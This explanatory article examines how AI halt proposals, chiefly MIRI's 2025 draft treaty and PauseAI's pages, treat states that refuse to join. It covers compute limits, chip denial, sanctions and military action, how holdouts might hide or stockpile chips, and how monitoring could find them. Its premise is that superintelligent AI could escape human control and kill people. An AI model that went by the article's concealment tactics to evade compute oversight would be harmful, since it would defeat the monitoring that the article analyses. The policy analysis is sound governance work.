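# How AI halt proposals treat states and actors that refuse to participate

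## Why does it matter if one country refuses to halt?

A halt plan is a published proposal to stop or cap the development of more capable AI, usually by a treaty between states. Most halt plans aim at artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their supporters fear that humans would lose control of ASI and that it would kill them, on purpose or as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Any halt plan has to deal with holdouts, which are states or other actors that refuse to join the halt or leave it, and may keep developing AI.

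### What a halt plan forbids

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that campaigns for a halt, has written a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model.

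The draft sets its limits in FLOP and H100-equivalents. FLOP (floating-point operations) are arithmetic steps, and the size of a training run is usually measured by the total number it uses. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and lets inspectors add up stocks of different chips. Under the draft, states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could do smaller ones freely. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

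A limit of 10^24 FLOP is low. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 21 times that limit, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

The chip rule reinforces the FLOP rule. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. If a developer gets half of that in practice, 16 chips need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. A small group with legal hardware could therefore do modest work unobserved, but it would need years to exceed the upper limit.

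Scher and colleagues would regulate computation because inspectors can count it. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. Algorithms matter just as much but are much harder to police. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what now takes 27 times as much computation. The draft would therefore also ban research that advances toward ASI, and would use interviews and whistleblower programmes to check on researchers.

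### The weakest-link argument

A climate treaty that covers most of the world's emissions does most of its job. Supporters of a halt think that AI is different, and their reasoning has three premises:

1. If anyone builds ASI with anything like present methods, everyone is in danger, wherever the builder happens to be.
2. A halt stops the states that accept it, and these will tend to be the cautious ones.
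3. The others carry on, and sooner or later one of them succeeds.

A halt that leaves out one capable developer therefore only postpones the danger, and leaves the final stage of development to whoever worries least. In a post about countries that stay outside its proposed treaty, MIRI describes how such countries could also stop a halt from forming. Governments that fear ASI hesitate to sign because they do not want to give up a lead and then be overtaken by a less careful country. If less careful countries do pull ahead, the coalition needs increasingly invasive and destabilising measures to hold them back.

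No treaty can change the first premise. Enforcement works on the third: it tries to ensure that whoever carries on cannot finish.

Experts disagree widely about the first premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold that ASI built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues, who share the worry, report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They offer that result as a reason for alarm, but it also means that most respondents put the chance below 10 percent.

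Some who doubt the premise expect AI systems to do much of the work on alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend) before ASI arrives, so a short pause might be enough. Others expect defensive technology and ordinary adaptation to keep pace, as they have with most dangerous inventions. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak or too untrustworthy to solve alignment, and that some attacks, possibly biological ones, cost far less than defending against them. No experiment can settle this disagreement in advance.

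Even if alignment turns out to be easy, other states would have cause to fear a country that refuses to halt. An ASI that obeyed its owner could, as Scher and colleagues note, give that owner unrivalled economic and military power. But that prospect also makes ASI worth pursuing, so a government that believes ASI can be controlled has a reason to stop its rivals and an equally good reason to keep going itself.

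### How much time a partial halt buys

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates cover only the time needed to reach the point where the leaders stopped. Scher and colleagues do not estimate how much longer it would take to reach ASI.

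Six months was a fair estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models at the time. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap has since narrowed, though by how much depends on the test.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), gives the shortest estimate. It compares the best publicly available proprietary models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4, 2026, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The measured lag grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight model, so by December 3 it stood at 93 days.

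Government testers have found longer gaps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in May. On tests that DeepSeek had selected, the model looked about two months behind. CAISI's tests included unpublished ones, which are harder to train for, so its figure is a more trustworthy measure of that model, but it predates the current leading Chinese models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks for DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Through most of 2025 it had measured a lag of six to 10 months. CAISI and the UK institute then jointly tested Kimi K3, the July 2026 predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly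 below the newest frontier models at hacking.

If the US alone halted in December 2026, Chinese models might catch up in about three months on general benchmarks, and perhaps about six months in a field such as hacking. Until the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared, American policymakers took comfort in estimates of a six- to 12-month lead, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

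The real delay could be longer than these gaps suggest. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, and a halt would also stop work on those. A follower that copies the leader's models or smuggles in the leader's chips would also slow down once the leader stopped. But a developer some months ahead has time to pause and examine a system that looks dangerous. If the leader alone halts early, it uses up that lead and makes the later race closer.

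The estimate of a couple of years for a joint halt is harder to check and may be too long. In Epoch AI's data, a model that the French company Mistral released in May 2025 scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. Mistral's score has a wide margin of error, but it suggests a lag of well under a year. However, Mistral could buy American chips, which would be much harder to get for a holdout facing the United States and China together.

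### Who holds out

Holdouts differ in what they own and how easy they are to find, so a measure that works against one may be useless against another.

A weak state outside the agreement has few chips and poses little direct danger, but members still have to pay to monitor it. MIRI observes that this cost discourages other countries, especially small ones, from joining early on, when there are many outsiders to monitor and few members to share the cost.

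A major power outside the agreement is a far harder problem. It already has the chips and the researchers, may have its own chip industry, and can retaliate. MIRI considers it vital that every country with a very large stock of advanced chips joins, and most of its thinking about outsiders assumes that the United States and China have both joined.

A member could also cheat in secret, by hiding a data centre or moving forbidden research to a country without inspectors. Secret projects are hard to find, and open ones may be very hard to stop. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on verification against hidden violations, and on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, disruption against open ones.

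A member that withdraws may be more dangerous than a country that never joined. It keeps its chips and trained staff, and the founding members are likely to be the states that hold most of the world's AI hardware.

The last kind of holdout is a company or group that shelters in a state that has not joined the agreement (a non-Party). Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so even a few who relocate could make a large difference to their new host. The host government may be unwilling to send them home or unable to control them, even if it has no ambition to build ASI itself.

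### Why a state might refuse

A government may refuse because it thinks the danger is remote or exaggerated. It may believe the danger and still hope to reach ASI before anyone can intervene, encouraged by companies that, as MIRI notes, would collect the profits of success without bearing all the harm of a catastrophe. It may expect its rivals to cheat. Scher and colleagues predict that China will assume the United States is hiding chips, and vice versa. A smaller state may expect the halt to protect it whether it joins or not, and leave the burden to others. Some governments will also object to inspections, which give foreigners continuing access to their data centres and could expose secrets unrelated to ASI.

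Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, that leaders who understood the threat would have no incentive to race, because they would gain nothing by building an AI that kills them. They suggest that people who imagine a defector are imagining a leader who sees a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They concede that some state might be reckless enough to take that bet, but they think the true odds are far worse.

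A leader's incentive to race depends heavily on the probability that ASI kills everyone. Call that probability *p*, and let *G* be what the leader expects to gain if it does not and *L* what the leader would lose if it does. If everyone else refrains, racing looks worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, or *G* > *L* × *p*/(1 − *p*). With *p* at 5 percent, the gain need only exceed a nineteenth of the loss. At 10 percent it must exceed a ninth, and at 95 percent it must exceed 19 times the loss, a gamble hardly anyone would accept. A risk high enough to justify a halt may therefore not deter every leader. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent risk of extinction is ample reason to stop, but a leader who agreed that the risk was 10 percent could still race if they wanted the gain badly enough.

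Fear can push the same way if a leader expects others to build ASI regardless. Scher and colleagues mention that Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. Going first gains nothing if ASI kills everyone no matter who builds it, but if the outcome depends on how careful the builder is, a frightened government that trusts itself more than its rivals has a reason to hurry. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) gives some sign of this mixture of fear and competition, describing the United States and China as racing to develop more powerful models even as they express concerns about them.

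Yudkowsky and Soares also point to North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has never used them against its enemies. The example is less reassuring than they intend, because North Korea showed restraint only after building the weapons. Nuclear weapons do their worst damage when used, but on Yudkowsky and Soares's account, building ASI is itself the catastrophe.

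If persuasion failed to convince one leader, the proposal expects the leaders of the other major powers to announce that they would treat any attempt to build ASI as a threat to their lives, and to use military force if they had to.

### Three tests for any measure

The first question about any measure, from a chip embargo to an air strike, is whether it stops the project. Many only slow it down. A strike that destroys a data centre may leave the researchers alive, copies of the algorithms intact and other chips running elsewhere. The value of the delay then depends entirely on what the members do with the time.

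The target of a measure might respond by hiding its machines, spreading them over many sites, finding another supplier or retaliating, so a measure that looks easy at first can become very burdensome.

Finally, a threat does the most good when nobody has to carry it out, but this requires the holdout to believe that the members will follow through, whatever the consequences for them. A government that puts the risk from ASI at 10 percent might well be unwilling to go to war with a nuclear power to prevent it, and the holdout may doubt the threat because it can anticipate that reluctance.

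## What do the published plans say about countries that refuse?

A draft treaty from 2023 and MIRI's draft of November 2025 both ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Under the 2023 text, a country that stays outside the treaty and ignores the limit faces no penalty. Under the MIRI text, members could refuse to sell such a country chips, impose sanctions on it and, as a last resort, destroy its AI hardware by military force. The campaign group PauseAI accepts that punishment may be necessary but leaves open who would decide on it, and when.

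### Plans that say little about outsiders

The earlier draft treaty, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it, so any two countries could bring it into force, even if neither had an AI industry. No article covers countries that don't join. Members would promise not to transfer AI systems above the compute cap to anyone, but they could still sell chips to a country that was building such a system.

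Two clauses might indirectly affect a country that refuses to join. The first requires members to report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the United Nations Security Council and to investigate credible threats. It describes the suspects as individuals and groups, which suggests companies or criminals more than governments, and any of the Council's five permanent members could veto a response. The second requires members to prepare and rehearse emergency plans for halting dangerous development. Miotti's examples are stopping a training run and withdrawing access to a model, which a government can normally order only companies under its own law to do.

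The treaty also gives outsiders little reason to join. Members would work to spread the benefits of safe AI worldwide, without favoring countries that accept the limits.

PauseAI (2024) calls for every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty, but sets no penalties for countries that refuse. The proposal leaves out Taiwan, which is not a UN member but makes most of the world's AI chips.

A separate PauseAI page, *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, deals with refusal more directly. It compares each country's position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting even though both would do better by cooperating. PauseAI therefore wants a treaty with strong enforcement. It says economic sanctions might be enough, but extreme cases might require military intervention. It also thinks the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the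 supply of AI chips tightly enough to keep them from uncooperative states. It does not define an extreme case or name a body that would identify one. It is also unclear whether a country that never signed would face punishment, since PauseAI writes of countries that fail to comply with the treaty.

PauseAI's two pages are hard to reconcile on whether one country should pause alone. In its proposal, PauseAI urges individual countries, above all the United States, to pause now. In its page on failure, it warns that an imperfect pause might be worse than none, such as a national pause that lets worse actors reach human-level AI first. Both can be right only if a national pause leads to a treaty before rivals catch up.

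The plans also disagree about what counts as refusal, so a country could join one coalition in good faith and still be a holdout according to another. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that their thresholds for regulation ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. They recommend a treaty that would require close oversight above a threshold and let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development when the risks were unacceptable. A country training a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed the limit in the MIRI draft but not PauseAI's limit of 10^25. PauseAI might still object, because it would also ban models that have more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or that seem likely to outperform GPT-4.

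The table compares the measures that each text names against countries outside the halt. "None" means that the text names no such measure.

| Plan | Date | Who must join | Economic measures | Sabotage | Military force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, draft treaty | 2023 | Any two states, to bring it into force | None | None | None, though members report suspects to the Security Council |
| PauseAI, proposal | October 2024 | All UN members; single countries should start now | None | None | None |
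| PauseAI, page on failed pauses | Undated | Parties to an international treaty; no minimum number | Sanctions; control of the chip supply | None | In extreme cases |
| Scher and colleagues, draft agreement | November 2025 | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Presumption against chip and equipment sales; trade and asset restrictions; visa bans | Cyber operations, as a last resort | Seizure or destruction of AI hardware, as a last resort |

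### How the MIRI agreement treats non-Parties

Under Article I of the MIRI draft, each Party promises not to develop ASI. It also promises to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by other Parties to prevent ASI development in non-Party states. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement confirms that members need not enforce the ban on outsiders themselves. A government that objected to a strike could therefore stay out of it, but it presumably could not send the target replacement chips.

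Scher and colleagues modelled Article I on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which nuclear-armed members promise not to help other countries acquire the bomb. They consider such a promise too weak for ASI. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining the NPT, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues think it could not survive even one such failure involving ASI.

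A second, broader rule in Article I allows only Parties to own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to ASI if nobody supervised them. A non-Party with a large data centre would therefore be at odds with the agreement from the day it took effect, even if it had not trained anything. Ownership alone would probably not justify force, since Article XII requires credible evidence of activity aimed at ASI. But the members would still not accept a non-Party's right to keep the chips it already has.

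Article VI governs trade. Members may sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval, but they need the consent of the Executive Council to sell one another chipmaking equipment. The Council is the agreement's governing body and initially consists of the United States and China. Sales of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a non-Party carry a presumption of denial, so exceptions are possible but whoever wants one must justify it. Members would also need authorisation to sell a non-Party other advanced chips, meaning those made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. This category includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, so the controls could affect much more than a country's AI industry.

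A company from a country outside the agreement could still rent AI chips inside a member country, where inspectors would check that it stayed within the training limits. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could go further and ban such rentals, or cut off online access to AI models.

In its post on non-Parties, MIRI adds several measures that are not in the treaty text. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement, so that firms there could not undercut members' firms by skimping on safety. Researchers who crossed members' red lines would risk arrest even if they moved abroad. MIRI also proposes rewards for joining, including use of the coalition's computing clusters, and technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries.

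A non-Party may still accept the treaty's limits. Taiwan's disputed status makes it awkward for Taiwan to sign a treaty alongside China, but its manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. If members treated Taiwan like any other non-Party, Article VI would discourage them from selling TSMC the machines it needs. Scher and colleagues would like an arrangement similar to the one Taiwan has for nuclear energy. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement for AI would also give other governments a way to take part if they accept the limits but cannot, or would rather not, sign.

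Article X encourages members, but does not oblige them, to help detect dangerous AI work in non-Party countries and to support one another's satellite and electronic surveillance of those countries. Scher and colleagues think an obligation is unnecessary because every government would want to know if someone were building ASI. That is plausible for the United States and China, which must each run their own verification programme under the same article, but a smaller member could reasonably decide to leave the surveillance to them.

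The most drastic measures in Scher and colleagues' agreement are the Protective Actions in Article XII, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of AI chips and military attacks on AI hardware. A Party may take them against any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that the target is trying to develop ASI or is about to. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", it must first try other approaches, such as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. MIRI's shorter *Summary* lists these peaceful measures alongside cyber and military action, while the treaty text separates them and makes force a last resort.

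### A worked example

Suppose American satellites and a defecting engineer both point to a data centre in a non-Party state, where a company is training a model that will exceed 10^24 FLOP. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the response could run as follows.

1. The United States shares its evidence with the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, which must pass everything it receives to both Washington and Beijing. The United States had no duty to look for the data centre, but it may have a duty to report it. Article IV requires a Party that discovers an illegal training run to report it and halt it. The clause does not mention territory. However, it appears among rules about training within members' own borders, and a duty to halt runs abroad would contradict MIRI's statement that members need not enforce the ban on outsiders.

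2. Members decide whether the run counts as an attempt to build ASI. Article II largely answers this for them. If a developer exceeds the limits without the inspectorate's authorisation, members must assume that it is aiming at ASI, so they need not prove what the company intends.

3. The Executive Council may ask the non-Party for information. If the United States and China both agree, it may also call for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. A Party would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. A non-Party has promised nothing and can refuse.

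4. Any member may restrict trade, freeze assets or ban visas on its own decision, or appeal to the Security Council. The Executive Council can call for sanctions after finding that a Party has broken the agreement, but Article XI gives it no equivalent procedure for an outsider.

5. If those measures fail, or if there is no time for them, any single Party may take a Protective Action. It needs no vote or permission, though it must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, immediately or as soon as security allows. The other Parties may help or stand aside, and they agree not to retaliate against a member that acts within the rules.

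6. The Executive Council then reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. The action must end once the coalition certifies that the work has stopped, once the owners verifiably surrender or destroy the hardware, or once the member that acted decides that the threat is over.

Individual governments thus decide whether to use force, and collective review comes afterwards. A non-Party also has fewer protections than a member that cheats. If one member accuses another under Article XI, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, and can then argue its case before the Executive Council. A non-Party has none of these rights. A member wanting to train a large medical or self-driving system could also apply for an exemption from the limit, but the draft describes no way for a non-Party to do so.

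The presumption in Article II could therefore apply to projects that are far from ASI. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. One was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a non-Party trained an equivalent model from scratch, members would have to presume that it was trying to build ASI. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need. As a result, a project that isn't trying to build ASI could still meet the conditions for a military response, and its main protection would be the requirement that the response be proportionate.

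A large training run could also finish before the sequence above is complete. If the chips again achieve half their theoretical speed, a data centre with 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. With 1,000 chips the run would take about three weeks, and with 100 nearly eight months. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be much harder to find. Members are therefore more likely to find the larger sites, but would have less time to respond to them.

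GPT-4's training went far beyond 10^24 FLOP, so reaching that level would not in itself be a catastrophe. But a site with 10,000 chips could match GPT-4's total in about seven weeks, which leaves little time to agree on sanctions, let alone see whether they work. Article XII lets members skip the peaceful steps when time is short, but it does not define an emergency or specify who declares one, so in practice the government that wanted to act would decide. Skipping those steps could easily become normal when the target is a large data centre.

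Scher and colleagues see the same problem in disputes between members. They set deadlines in hours and days, hoping that governments will wait for a ruling before they strike. They concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The draft provides for no such ruling when the target is a country outside the agreement.

### Should a treaty spell out its threats?

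Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt could work without a clause like Article XII. Similar agreements often leave the possibility of force unstated. The NPT does not authorise members to bomb a nuclear programme, but Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

They give two reasons for stating the threat explicitly. The first is deterrence. A government tempted to build ASI should know in advance what will provoke a response and how far the response could go. If it has to guess, it may guess wrong, or gradually test how much the members will tolerate. This matters most for leaders who think ASI would benefit them, because warnings about extinction will not deter them.

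Their other reason is that drafters can limit a threat only if they write it down, rather than leaving an unwritten understanding that someone will probably bomb the data centre. Article XII, for instance, rules out using a Protective Action as a pretext for conquest or regime change, and provides for the review described above.

A written clause could also help prevent conflict between members. If the United States attacked a data centre in a country friendly to China without prior agreement, China might see it as the start of a wider campaign. Under Article XII, China would have agreed in advance not to treat a measured action as a provocation, though it might not keep that promise in a crisis.

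MIRI itself has cast some doubt on the deterrence argument. Its essay *The Coalition* (2025), which compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, argues that deterrence cannot prevent ASI because too many powerful actors believe they can win the race. It says societies that want to survive would have to defeat these projects by making it impossible for anyone to build ASI unsafely. A footnote softens the claim, adding that it may be enough for worried governments to fear that such actors exist.

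The essay and the treaty can both be right if holdouts differ in how determined they are. A government that is only tempted to build ASI might back down when it sees a clear threat, but one that is determined to build it would use the treaty's text to learn which activities members watch for and which equipment they would attack. It could then hide or protect its chips before starting. For that government, the members' ability to find and stop the project matters far more than the wording of the treaty.

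The threat may also be less clear than it looks, because the training threshold can change. If the head of the inspectorate sees a security risk, he or she can lower it immediately, for up to 30 days, before the Executive Council has to approve the change. Scher and colleagues want this power so that the limits can keep pace with better algorithms. But a non-Party that had carefully stayed below the old threshold could find itself above the new one with little or no warning and no say in the change.

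The plan also faces a political objection. A treaty normally binds only the states that consent to it, but this one limits what countries that never signed may own and build. A government outside the agreement would see the two leading AI powers keep their chips, reserve chipmaking for themselves and their partners, and claim a right to attack anyone who tried to catch up. It could easily conclude that the warnings about extinction were cover for a cartel. Explicit threats would make it easier for that government to persuade its public of this, and might deter the countries that MIRI hopes to recruit.

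The founders of MIRI's proposed agreement would also give something up. MIRI stresses that the agreement would stop superpowers, as well as terrorists and rogue states, from developing dangerous AI. The United States and China would have to abandon their own pursuit of artificial superintelligence, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep the weapons it denies to everyone else. Countries that joined MIRI's agreement could keep using AI chips under supervision.

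Scher and colleagues also present Article XII as an application of the right of self-defence that states already have under the UN Charter. If they are right, members would be announcing how they intend to use an existing right, without claiming new authority over outsiders. The scope of that right is legally contested. The argument is in any case weaker for the rule on owning chips, because members' general freedom to decide whom they sell to does not give them a say over hardware that another country already has.

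The choice of who governs the agreement strengthens the objection. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published by If Anyone Builds It to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's book, has almost the same Article I, including the rule denying chips to non-Parties. But it gives overall control to a conference where each member has one vote. Its executive council takes most decisions by majority and has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for states elected by the conference. A country deciding whether to join could expect a vote and perhaps a turn on the council.

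Scher and colleagues replaced this structure with a council of two, which may later admit others. They argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer states have to approve each change, and that the arrangement reflects where power over AI lies. The United States and China might well refuse to let 13 other governments outvote them on their own security. But under the newer draft, all other countries would make the same sacrifices and face the same threats, with much less say in how the members use those threats.

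## Can cutting off chips keep a holdout from advancing?

Both MIRI and PauseAI count on chip denial, which means refusing to sell a holdout AI chips, chipmaking equipment or remote computing. This could probably prevent frontier training for years in a country with few AI chips, but it would mostly just delay a country that already has tens of thousands of chips or makes its own. The United States has tried a version of chip denial on China since October 2022, and China has fallen far behind in hardware but continues to compete in AI.

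### The AI chip supply chain

Companies in several countries work on an AI chip before anyone can use it, and some of them have no real competitors.

Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips but owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips. Most AI chips use versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run it. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* puts the cost of a modern chip factory at $10 billion to $20 billion.

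To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to project patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* (If Anyone Builds It), each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. ASML relies on the German company Zeiss for optics that probably nobody else could make. Japanese companies dominate the supply of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern.

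An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to avoid leaving it idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate that market. A packaging company then joins the processor and memory into one unit, and a server maker installs the units in racks.

According to *If Anyone Builds It*, even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to reproduce this chain. Members of a halt would not have to block every part of it, because a country without EUV machines or high-bandwidth memory will struggle to make competitive AI chips in quantity, even if it can buy everything else.

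### What members would withhold

Chipmaking equipment matters more in the long run than chips. Scher and colleagues note that an AI chip typically lasts a few years, while a factory can make new ones for many years. They worry that a country might join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then withdraw, so their draft restricts equipment sales more tightly than chip sales, even between members.

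Members might also be able to disable some equipment they have already sold. PauseAI reports that ASML's machines have remote kill switches, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. The switches would be no use against SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, because export controls have kept it from buying EUV machines.

Remote computing is harder to control than hardware, since a company can train a model on chips it never imports. The MIRI draft would let outsiders rent chips in member countries under inspection, and would keep a ban as a fallback. A ban would deprive the holdout of some computing power, but members would also see less of what its developers were doing. The larger gap is that the holdout could rent chips in other countries outside the agreement, where there would be no inspectors.

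Denial also depends on members keeping track of their own chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose combining export controls with production quotas and a global chip registry, so that missing chips would show up in the records. If members still could not prevent smuggling, Scher and colleagues suggest, they could stop making AI chips altogether, though they would lose the useful work new chips would have done.

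A holdout cut off from new chips would gradually lose the ones it has, but perhaps quite slowly. Data centres often replace working chips because better ones have come out. The MIRI draft would ban research into better AI chips, so a holdout's old chips would stay competitive for longer than old chips do today.

### What a holdout could do with the chips it has

Scher and colleagues make two assumptions when they estimate training times, which they call realistic but optimistic. Developers use FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits, and get half of the chip's theoretical speed. An H100 then performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, so:

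training time in seconds = FLOP ÷ (number of H100s × 10^15)

Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, while 10,000 would need 28 hours. The 10,000 chips would need about 117 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Every run would take twice as long in a 16-bit format, so the 16 chips would need four years to reach the limit.

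The table extends the calculation to other sites. The fourth column assumes that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and the last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily governments could find a site of that size.

| H100s at the site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to match today's 10^26 run three years from now | How easy to find |
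|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 10 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | 4 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | 6 weeks | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | 14 months | Difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | 7 years | Difficult |

An embargo on new chips would not slow any of these runs. A country with 10,000 H100s could pass the draft's limit the day after members announced the embargo, and finish the larger run in under four months, long before its chips wore out. So the chips a country already owns when it refuses to join matter at least as much as anything members later refuse to sell it.

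In practice a developer would need longer, because it must also run experiments and recover from failures. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that slow memory or slow connections between chips can also keep a cluster running well below its theoretical speed. Nobody knows how much computation ASI would take, so these times are not estimates of how long a holdout would need to build it.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that a government that saw a ban coming could also stockpile chips. Barnett is a MIRI researcher who co-wrote the institute's draft treaty. Long public negotiations would give such a government plenty of time to buy, so members would need to start restricting sales before they had a treaty.

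### How better algorithms weaken an embargo

After three years of threefold annual improvement, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10^24. The site with 10,000 H100s could reach it in four days instead of 117, or the holdout could keep the 117-day schedule and use only 370 chips.

A threefold yearly improvement in algorithms would easily outpace the ageing of the hardware. If a holdout lost a quarter of its chips every year, it would have 42 percent of them left after three years, but with the better algorithms those would do more than 11 times the work its full stock did at the start. It would have to lose two-thirds of its chips every year to cancel out the improvement.

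Progress could be faster than that. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly reduction in the computation needed that range from threefold to sixtyfold. One year at the top of that range would bring a larger reduction than three years at the bottom. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

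However, these rates come from a period when thousands of researchers in many countries published their work and built on one another's. Countries that joined a halt would ban that research. A small holdout would then have to find its own improvements with few skilled researchers, and would probably progress much more slowly than the whole field has. China would be much less affected because it has a large research community.

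AI that could do the research itself would remove much of that protection. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of just a few can run the finished model. A holdout with a model good enough to improve algorithms could make progress without another large training run. Cutting off chips is therefore much more useful before such a model exists than after a holdout has built or stolen one.

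### Which sites members could find

Members need to know what chips a holdout has, if only to judge whether the embargo is working. Power use reveals large sites. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can photograph the transmission lines needed to supply that much power, and the waste heat shows up in thermal images.

Putting the site underground would not solve the power problem. *If Anyone Builds It* considers the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, an American military bunker whose diesel generators could probably run about 10,000 advanced chips. The generators would burn about one tank truck of fuel a day, and a site with 200,000 chips would need 20 truckloads a day. A state could bury its transmission lines instead, but satellites could observe the digging.

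For smaller sites, Scher and colleagues rely on methods such as compulsory reporting, inspections and interviews with technicians, which work best where the government cooperates. In a holdout, members would have to depend on spies, defectors, sales records and information from the black market. They might miss a 1,000-chip cluster there that they could have found in a member state.

Finding a site is also easier than measuring it. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) uses commercial satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. It estimates the campus's power capacity from the cooling equipment on its buildings, and one image showed fans turning. It puts the working chips at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Intelligence agencies have better sources,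 but an uncertainty that large could hide a lot of training.

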